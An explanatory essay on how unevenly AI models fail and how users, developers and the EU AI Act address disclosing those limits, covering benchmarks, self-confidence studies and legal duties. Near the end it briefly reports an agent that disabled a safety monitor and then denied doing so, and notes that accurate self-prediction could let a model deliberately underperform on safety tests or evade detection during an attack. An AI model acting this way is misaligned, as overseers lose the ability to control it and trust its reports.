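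In the model, using the AI on a task has a value of 1 − error/q, and not using it has a value of 0. So q is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using, and it is small when mistakes are serious. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI if its average error is at most q.

On the bridge, the average error is 6.8/6, or about 1.13. A benchmark that weighted every span equally would give 5/6, or about 0.83. The table shows what this means for a user with a q of 1.

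| What the user knows | Where the user relies on the tool | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's average error | Everywhere | −0.13 (the benchmark suggests +0.17) |
| The true average error | Nowhere | 0 |
| Which spans are short | On the short spans | +0.13 |
| The error at every point | On the short spans and the first and last 1.17 metres of each long one | +0.24 |

The first user could be a company that buys an AI tool because it scored well on benchmarks, but whose staff then do worse with the tool than without it.

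For the general case, Gans scatters the known points at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ. A long gap contains more tasks than a short one, and with random scatter the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ, twice the average. Dividing by six gives an average error of 1/(3λ), so a user who can't see the gaps should adopt the tool only if:

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

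A user who can see the gaps benefits from any tool, however little it knows, by using it only near the known points.

### More knowledge does not even out the gaps

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span falls to 2.5 metres and the average the walker experiences falls to 3.4, but the walker still takes 80% of their steps on the longer spans. Adding more points at random also shortens the gaps on average without making them more alike.

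This is still an improvement. The largest error on the bridge is now 1, so a user with a q of 1 can rely on the tool everywhere and no longer needs to know where the gaps are. But a user with a q of 0.5 faces the same choices the first user faced before. As models improve, the people who face this problem are those with more at stake.

Evening out the gaps can help without any additional knowledge. If the same pylons stood 5 metres apart, the average error would be 0.83, and a user with a q of 1 could benefit from using the tool without seeing the gaps. The position of an extra pylon matters for the same reason. Adding one in the middle of a long span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the experienced average falls from 6.8 to 3.6. Adding it in the middle of a short span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the experienced average barely changes, at 6.6. A benchmark that weights every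 span equally would show the same improvement in both cases, so a developer trying to raise its score would have no reason to choose the better position.

The conclusion that uneven gaps persist therefore depends on assuming that new knowledge is added without regard to where the worst gaps are. Developers can instead look for clusters of failures and train the model on those. Gans treats this as a separate kind of investment and finds that it becomes more valuable, relative to adding knowledge in general, as a model grows.

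### Why learning the map is slow

Most users have to find the gaps by trial and error. Gans describes a user who tests the tool on one task at a time, gets an imperfect reading of its error, and assumes that similar tasks have similar errors. Gans assumes this user is unusually diligent and always tests the task they know least about.

After t tests, the remaining uncertainty about the least understood task is at most a constant multiple of γ(t)/t, where γ(t) is the most that could be learned about the whole map from t tests. When tasks can differ in more ways, there is more to learn, so this limit falls more slowly. For one standard kind of rough map (a Matérn kernel with smoothness ½), halving the limit takes roughly four times as many tests when tasks differ in one way, and 64 times as many when they differ in five.

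Gans's "speed limit" formula puts a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees that a diligent tester learns at least this fast but doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster. A simpler calculation makes a better case for slow learning. Suppose each feature of a task has ten possible levels, and testing one combination reveals nothing about any other. Mapping one feature takes ten tests, mapping three takes 1,000, and mapping six takes a million. Someone who uses a chatbot only to fill in the same kind of form has few features to learn, but there are far too many for someone who asks it about anything.

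Caution can stop users from learning what a tool can do. A user who avoids tasks on which the tool once failed won't see when a new version starts to succeed on them, and so doesn't benefit from the improvement. Gans calls this the abstention trap. The proof assumes that an update never makes any task worse and that a test reveals nothing about distant tasks. Bansal and colleagues found that real updates can shift errors from some tasks to others, so users also risk relying on the tool for a task it no longer does safely. Users can easily escape the trap if they hear from a colleague that the new version works, or occasionally retry a task that used to fail.

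### How far the model applies to chatbots

The exact threshold of 1/(3λ) depends on the random drift of the correct answers and the random scatter of the known points. The broader result, that uneven gaps raise the average error, holds for other patterns of gaps. But it holds only if users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may be the least realistic assumption for chatbots. Models learn from what people have written, and people probably ask most about subjects that have been written about a lot. A walker who took 80% of their steps on the short spans would experience an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, so the benchmark's 5 metres would be too pessimistic. Gans's walker is more like a specialist who asks about obscure subjects.

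The model also contains no measurements of a real AI system. It explains how unevenness would affect users, but someone has to find out separately how uneven a particular system is.

### Measuring unevenness with a single number

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index for this purpose. It compares a model with people. For each task i, the first step is to calculate:

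zᵢ = (model's score − people's average score) ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

A z of 1 means the model scores one standard deviation above the human average. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest capping z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result doesn't dominate the index.

A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them on every task. Such a model would have the same relative strengths and weaknesses as people, so human projection would be a good guide to where it struggles.

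The worked example uses a school mathematics competition with 15 questions (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People's average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Standard deviation of people's scores | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the difference between the z-scores:

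- Gemini 2.5 Pro: (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.50
- Gemini 3 Pro: (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91

The newer model appears much smoother, mainly because it improved more on the puzzles. But adding a third task could reverse the comparison. If both models scored two standard deviations below people on it, the older model's index would be 1.70 and the newer one's 1.76.

The choice of tests affects the result in other ways. A perfect mathematics score gives a z of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had little room to improve there, and almost any further progress on the puzzles would lower its index. The two tests also compare the models with different groups of people. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, and comparing the models with ordinary adults instead would probably raise both mathematics z-scores and make the models look more jagged. Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method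 and don't endorse these two benchmarks.

A single number, even one based on hundreds of tasks, could show users that a model is uneven but not where. The separate z-scores are more useful, especially for practical skills such as writing or coding, which Morris and colleagues think users would find easier to interpret than psychological categories such as memory. But these scores are still averages, so they don't show which puzzles a model gets wrong.

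Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get the best results from the model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble the users' work. This comparison comes closer than any other measurement in the proposal to testing whether people know where a model fails.

### Easy questions that the best models sometimes get wrong

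*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, provides the most recent evidence on unevenness. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout. This lets the researchers test whether a model still answers correctly when a question is repeated or changed slightly.

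| | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries, measured by family | 100% |
| Consistently right across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The second row shows that the best models could answer these questions, so their remaining failures came from inconsistency. Cheaper and faster models can be much less reliable. Across all 18 models tested, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

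These figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure also had to seem absurd for such a capable system. Questions chosen this way will produce more failures, and more surprising ones, than everyday questions do.

### Are rare failures easier or harder to foresee?

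When a system fails less often, its users have fewer mistakes to learn from. Someone who checks 50 answers from a tool that is wrong 20% of the time will find about ten errors, perhaps enough to notice a pattern. At an error rate of 3%, they will find one or two on average, and about one user in five will find none. Even organised searches now need many people. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company launched the benchmark alongside a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.

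Inconsistency makes individual failures even harder to predict. If a model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the most a user can know beforehand is the probability of an error. Trying a task once is therefore a poor test. A model that fails one time in four will usually pass a single trial, and it will pass four in a row about 32% of the time.

But rare failures can be easier to foresee as a group if most are of the same kind. On the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. "Be careful when the answer depends on looking closely at a picture" is a short rule that users can apply before they know the right answer. They may also need to examine the picture themselves, because giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

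Whether the rule is worth following depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a model makes 30 errors on 1,000 tasks, and 22 of them fall among 300 tasks that involve pictures. Its error rate is about 7% on the picture tasks and 1% on the others. With the earlier payoffs of 4 and −16 cents, the user should ignore the rule and accept everything, because the model is right on about 93% of picture tasks, well above the 80% needed to break even. If a mistake costs between about 13 and 86 times what a right answer earns, the user should refuse the model's answers on picture tasks and accept the rest. Above that, the user should refuse all the answers, even though 97% are right, unless there is a better way to find the errors.

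## Models that predict their own failures

A rule such as "be careful with pictures" leaves the user to decide when it applies and how seriously to take it. A system could instead warn the user case by case. According to The Decoder, OpenAI thinks models should signal when they are unsure, then use outside tools, ask for help or stop answering instead of guessing. If models did this reliably, users might not need to learn where they fail.

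The case for having models predict their own failures is strongest with general-purpose models. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything can't test enough kinds of task to learn where it fails, and an update can change where it fails. Warnings generated for each case avoid both problems. They could also cover errors that depend on something the user can't see. In the original payoff example, a tool that flagged its 20 errors and nothing else would earn its user $3.20 from the first day, before the user had learned anything about it.

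The reliability score in the skin-lesion study was a warning of this kind, though separate software calculated it. A user can ask a language model directly how likely it is to succeed.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

A model's predictions of its own success can be wrong in two ways. The model can be overconfident, and its overconfidence is the average success rate it predicts minus the rate it achieves. Its predictions can also fail to separate successes from failures, which is called poor discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination with a score called AUROC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

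The table compares three imaginary tools that are each right on 80 of 100 cases. The payoffs are again 4 and −16 cents, and the user accepts whenever the tool's stated confidence is at least 80%.

| Tool | Confidence on the 80 right answers | Confidence on the 20 wrong answers | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.5 | $0 |
| B | 98% | 88% | 16 points | 1 | $0 |
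| C | 95% | 20% | 0 points | 1 | $3.20 |

Tool A's confidence is accurate on average but can't help anyone find an error. Tool B's confidence is too high, so a user who takes it literally accepts everything. But a user who notices that B is wrong whenever it reports 88% can start requiring 95% and will then earn $3.20 too. Overconfidence is therefore easier to work around. In Li and Steyvers' dot-counting game, people learned to interpret a systematically overconfident AI about as well as an accurate one.

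Real models fall in between. Suppose a tool assigns 88% confidence to 68 cases and gets 60 right, and assigns 63% to the other 32 and gets 20 right. Its discrimination is about 0.68. A user who accepts only the first group earns $1.12, about a third of what perfect warnings would be worth.

### Asking models before they try

In most studies, researchers ask a model for its confidence after it has answered. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked beforehand, when a user could still give the task to someone else.

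Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python programming tasks and models from three families: Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve the problem yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The model attempted the task in a separate session. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its estimate.

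Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt had warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable and they tended to get better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Most Claude models were still worse at this than several of the Llama and GPT models.

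Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues, which used trivia and hand-drawn pictures and found that language models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

### Learning from failure

In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of coding work, one after another. It could decline each offer or accept it, earning $1 if its code was correct and losing $1 if it was incorrect. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

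Half of the tasks came from a set that every model had solved, and half from a set that every model had failed. Accepting every task or declining every task would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect predictor would earn $4.50 over nine offers. The selection left out tasks that only some models could do, so telling the two kinds apart was probably easier than in ordinary work.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the tasks by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After repeated failures, all the models still predicted, on average, that they would succeed more than half the time.

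The models that improved did so mainly by declining more work, since their discrimination rose only slightly. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't. It earns 0.5 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $0.30, or 20 cents per offer, and would earn nothing if it accepted everything. Like the user who raises the threshold for tool B, these models made better use of a ranking they already had.

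With few exceptions, the models also accepted tasks when their predicted likelihood of success was above a certain level and declined the rest, which suggests that the stated figures reflect whatever guides their choices. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational but based on overly high estimates.

The improvement depended on someone marking every attempt and leaving the results in the conversation, so a user who started a new conversation without those results would find the model as overconfident as before.

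### Confidence during a long task

A model might predict better once it has started work and seen how hard the task is. The third experiment tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in software projects. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, they estimated their chance of fixing the bug.

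All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first step.

The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail. For example, two tasks might both start at 70%. After ten steps, the task that will succeed might be at 90% and the other at 75%, but after 50 steps both could be near 95%. The models' late forecasts were less informative than their early ones, whereas a manager would expect a contractor's forecasts to become more informative as the deadline approaches.

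Several Sonnet models were significantly better still at telling their successes from their failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work, so a user may learn more from a separate review at the end than from the running estimates. Models with extended reasoning predicted about as well as the others or worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

### Do newer agents give better warnings?

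The newest models in those experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from autumn 2025. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps using tools, and rated their own confidence when they had finished. The tests used the 165 GAIA tasks, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 of the airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

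Predictability is one of four dimensions of reliability in the paper, and it has three measures. For calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. They give the example of a team that lets a coding agent block changes to a program whenever it is more than 85% confident of having found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it says 90%, it will hold up dozens of good changes. The second measure is discrimination, again as AUROC. The third, the Brier score, combines the two:

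1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, then, newer models' confidence is closer to their real success rate but no more useful for identifying which tasks they will fail.

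Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with the Brier score, but this score can hide the difference. Tools A and B both score about 0.84, although B's confidence can be worth $3.20 to a user and A's is worth nothing. A tool that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95. The score can therefore rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes, even if its warnings are no more informative than before.

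The τ-bench results also need some caution because they exclude 24 of the original 50 tasks, in which other researchers had found errors. Excluding them improved the calibration scores in particular, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. But with only 26 tasks left, a strong model may fail on just a few, which makes its discrimination hard to measure.

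Inconsistent behavior also limits how well failures can be predicted. The researchers measured consistency by running each task five times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, and could in principle predict every failure. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04, and the best it could do is predict a 60% chance each time. Consistency was low in all 15 models, so some of their failures may be impossible for the models or their users to foresee.

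Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may give better warnings, but discrimination in the GAIA results did not improve as models became more capable.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) introduced the current version, which makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

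Under the rules described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should make errors and risks visible, and must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know that it has. It should also state its assumption or ask when a request is unclear or an action would be costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

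*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude models should act and why. Users can more easily check a specific rule, such as the one about deleted files, but a general disposition to be honest could cover situations that no rule mentions.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A model could also follow every rule about honesty and still mislead its users by honestly reporting a wrong estimate. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested seem to have reported the same estimates they acted on, and those estimates were too high, so fixing the problem takes better predictions as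 well as more candour.

Better predictions would also carry some risk. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid detection by attempting only steps it predicts will succeed. To deliberately score below its real ability on a safety test, a model would likewise need to know which questions it could answer. Current models' overconfidence would make them miss their target score by enough for testers to notice.

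### What users still have to know

A warning that arrives with the answer is too late to help the user plan. If an agent works on a report for two hours and then estimates a 40% chance that it is correct, the user can reject the report but has lost the two hours. If the agent has already issued a refund or deleted a file, the estimate may come too late to prevent the damage. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that people may be able to tolerate unpredictable failures on one task in ten if somebody reviews the agent's work, but not if the agent works unsupervised.

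Asking a model beforehand whether it will fail, as Barkan and colleagues did, helps with tasks that the user can already describe. But a company choosing a tool or deciding how many people to hire needs to know which kinds of work the tool can handle, often before the individual tasks exist.

Users also have to know how to interpret the warnings. The same models can tell their likely successes from their likely failures well on customer service tasks and poorly on web research, so a user who has found the warnings dependable on one kind of task may wrongly trust them on another. If a model were overconfident by the same amount everywhere, users could raise the confidence they require once and leave it there, which would be much easier than learning where the model fails.

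Sometimes the cause of a model's error also prevents the model from warning the user. If a model misreads a clock in a photograph, it may be just as confident as when it reads one correctly. The user then gets a wrong answer without a warning, and may be less likely to check it if the model's earlier warnings were useful.

A model's account of what it has done can also be false. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. Adjusting a confidence threshold doesn't protect against this, so users need an independent record of the agent's actions.

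If a model gives only a probability, such as "I'm 60% sure", the user can only accept or reject the answer, even when the probability is accurate. A specific reason, such as "The clock is too blurred to read", lets the user take another photograph and anticipate the same problem next time.

Users could test a model's warnings by writing down its stated confidence on each task and checking whether it succeeded. But when failures are rare, one user will see too few to tell whether the model was less confident on the tasks it failed. Developers can run thousands of tests, so they are much better placed to measure how well the warnings work on each kind of task and publish the results.

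## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to disclose limitations

Developers may be best placed to publish what they find in testing, but they don't always choose to. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require some of them to document their systems' limitations. As of December 2026, the most detailed of these duties does not yet apply because an amending law postponed it in July.

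### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. For example, a company that makes an image classifier is a provider and the hospital that uses it is a deployer, but someone at home asking a chatbot about car seats is neither.

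The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas such as law enforcement. Most systems are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page cites an estimate, made when the Commission was preparing its proposal, that 85% of AI systems would remain unregulated.

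### What providers must tell deployers

Every high-risk system must come with instructions for use. The law, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires these to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, how the provider measured it, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
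- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- when appropriate, performance on particular groups of people
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- measures for human oversight

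The circumstances that affect accuracy are boundary conditions, and performance by group resembles the behaviour descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested. A provider could therefore comply by giving users warnings they can act on. Much vaguer warnings would probably also comply, since the article doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a circumstance, and "when appropriate" makes it debatable whether a provider must report on groups at all.

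The word "known" creates another difficulty, because a provider that looks hard for failures will have more to disclose than one that doesn't. A provider that never compares its system's errors across different X-ray machines, for example, has no known weakness to report. Ignorance isn't a complete excuse, since the duty also covers foreseeable circumstances and the Act separately requires a risk management system.

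### What the people in charge should understand

Under the human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people whom the deployer puts in charge of it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to stop the system and to disregard or reverse its output.

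Under the same article, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This awareness is useful, but it isn't enough to identify which outputs are wrong.

Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to understand the system, but it doesn't require anyone to check that they do, for example by asking them to predict its failures on new cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could meet the second requirement by appointing an experienced radiologist who knows very little about the classifier.

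Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely, including to companies whose staff use an ordinary chatbot. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. In July 2026 the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduced this to taking measures "to support the development of AI literacy", with no obligation to guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones. The Act's definition of literacy includes awareness of AI's opportunities and risks, so a general course might well satisfy the duty without covering where the company's own tools fail.

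### What applies in December 2026

The amending law left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 unchanged but moved the dates they apply from. The table combines that law with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In force since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| Information about general-purpose models (Article 53) | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
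| Instructions and oversight for Annex III uses (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions and oversight for regulated products (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The European Union explained that it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and their providers can keep selling new units of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

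### A hospital buys an image classifier

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to flag chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, and Article 13 already applies to the classifier. The middle column lists invented examples of what the instructions might include.

| Required information | What the instructions might state | What a doctor still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Flags possible pneumonia in adults, for a radiologist to check | How it responds to other diseases that look similar |
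| Accuracy | Flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and clears 90% of those without | Which of today's results are wrong |
| Circumstances that affect accuracy | Less accurate on images from portable machines | Whether this hospital's portable machines cause more errors than the ones in the test |
| Performance on groups | Misses more cases in patients over 80 | Which patients over 80 it will miss |
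| Planned changes | The provider will retrain it every year | Whether retraining will introduce errors on cases it used to get right |

The line about portable machines is the most useful, because a doctor can see where an image came from and may be able to order another one. The line about accuracy could mislead a doctor even if it is true. If half the patients in the provider's test had pneumonia, 90% of the flags in that test were right. If only 50 of every 1,000 patients at the hospital have it, the classifier flags 45 of them and 95 of the 950 who don't, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right, even though its overall accuracy is still 90%. The duty to help deployers interpret the output arguably covers this problem, but Article 13 doesn't mention it.

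The provider can find patterns in the classifier's errors more easily than the hospital can, which is a good reason to require disclosure. Among those 1,000 patients, the classifier misses five cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a pattern. A provider that tested it on 10,000 patients, half of them with pneumonia, would have 500 missed cases to sort by age, machine and stage of disease. The hospital would have to check about 100,000 patients to find as many.

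The patients in the provider's tests may differ from the hospital's, though. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, a sign that one classifier was likely to be wrong at one hospital was a sign that it was likely to be right at another. A careful hospital would also try the classifier on its own old X-rays before relying on it. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system in use and report serious problems to the provider, which should help the provider learn of failures that its tests missed, but it doesn't require deployers to run a trial like this first.

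The hospital may wait a long time for such instructions under this law, or never get them. A classifier that is a medical device falls in the last row of the timetable, and the exemption for existing models could apply even after August 2028. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit duties such as Article 13. A separate reform of medical-device law could go further. It was proposed in December 2025 and was still under debate in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release issued that month by the TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification companies, warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association's members have a commercial interest in testing requirements,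 but the concern is relevant to anyone counting on Article 13 in hospitals.

### Who is responsible when the limits are in writing

Written limits also make it easier to hold someone responsible. If the provider claims in the instructions that the classifier is equally accurate on images from portable machines, and it does much worse on them, the hospital and the regulator can point to a false statement. If the provider warns against using those images and the hospital uses them anyway, the hospital has broken its duty to follow the instructions.

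This gives providers a reason to warn about everything. A list as broad as the one in Tesla's manual protects the manufacturer better than it prepares the driver. The requirement to be concise should discourage such lists, but the requirement to be complete encourages them. Regulators will have to decide how many warnings are too many, and they have no cases to learn from until the duty applies.

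### What makers of general-purpose models must pass on

A pneumonia classifier does one job, so its provider can at least list the main conditions that affect its performance. But the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know what other companies will build with it. On the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, lawmakers explain that those companies need a good understanding of the model, both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal obligations.

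According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, makers of general-purpose AI models must give documentation to developers who build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Model makers may still protect trade secrets. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

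The minimum contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page require much less. They include the tasks the model is intended for, its architecture, number of parameters, licence and maximum input size, and information about the training data. They don't include error rates, test results or known failures. A company building a tool to summarise contracts would learn how long a contract the model can accept, but not how often it overlooks a clause. The general duty to explain limitations still applies, so a maker that supplied only the listed items could be in breach.

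Model makers must record the results of their evaluations, but Article 53 requires them to give those results to the authorities on request, not to the companies that build on the model. The minimum list of information those companies must receive leaves the results out. Nobody could list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance, but that doesn't explain the omission, because the maker has already run these tests.

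One of the July amendments is more direct. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider under the Act, and the original provider must then tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" where the new provider needs this to comply. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a chatbot company could avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. This rule also does not apply until the high-risk dates.

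Companies that build on a model can report a suspected breach of Article 53, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. To complain, a company first has to realise that something is missing from the documentation, which may happen only after the model has failed.

### Model cards and system cards

Some developers describe their models' limits without being legally required to. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that reports a model's intended uses and its performance under different conditions and for different groups of people. A system card describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. AI companies now often publish one or the other with a new release.

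Model makers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and may use it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 53 of the AI Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (ETO AGORA) commits signatories to keep model documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that build on the model.

| Document | Who receives it | Must it give accuracy? | Must it describe when performance suffers? |
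|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 instructions | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| Article 53 documentation | Companies building on the model | Not expressly | Only under the general duty to explain limitations |
| Voluntary model or system card | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | The developer decides | The developer decides |

Like other written warnings, a card helps people foresee failures only if it describes conditions they can recognise. Developers can describe such conditions even for systems with too many uses to list. For example, a card could report in one sentence Kelly and colleagues' finding that most errors on easy questions involved visual perception, though no such sentence could cover every failure.

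Voluntary cards have a clear advantage over the Act's instructions because ordinary users can read them. Article 13 information goes to the hospital, and Article 14 is meant to bring the important parts to the doctor, but neither article requires anyone to give it to the patient. For Annex III uses, deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, though this duty doesn't include explaining the system's limits and doesn't cover a medical device that is high-risk only as a product. Chatbot providers must let people know that they are dealing with an AI, but don't have to tell them what it gets wrong.
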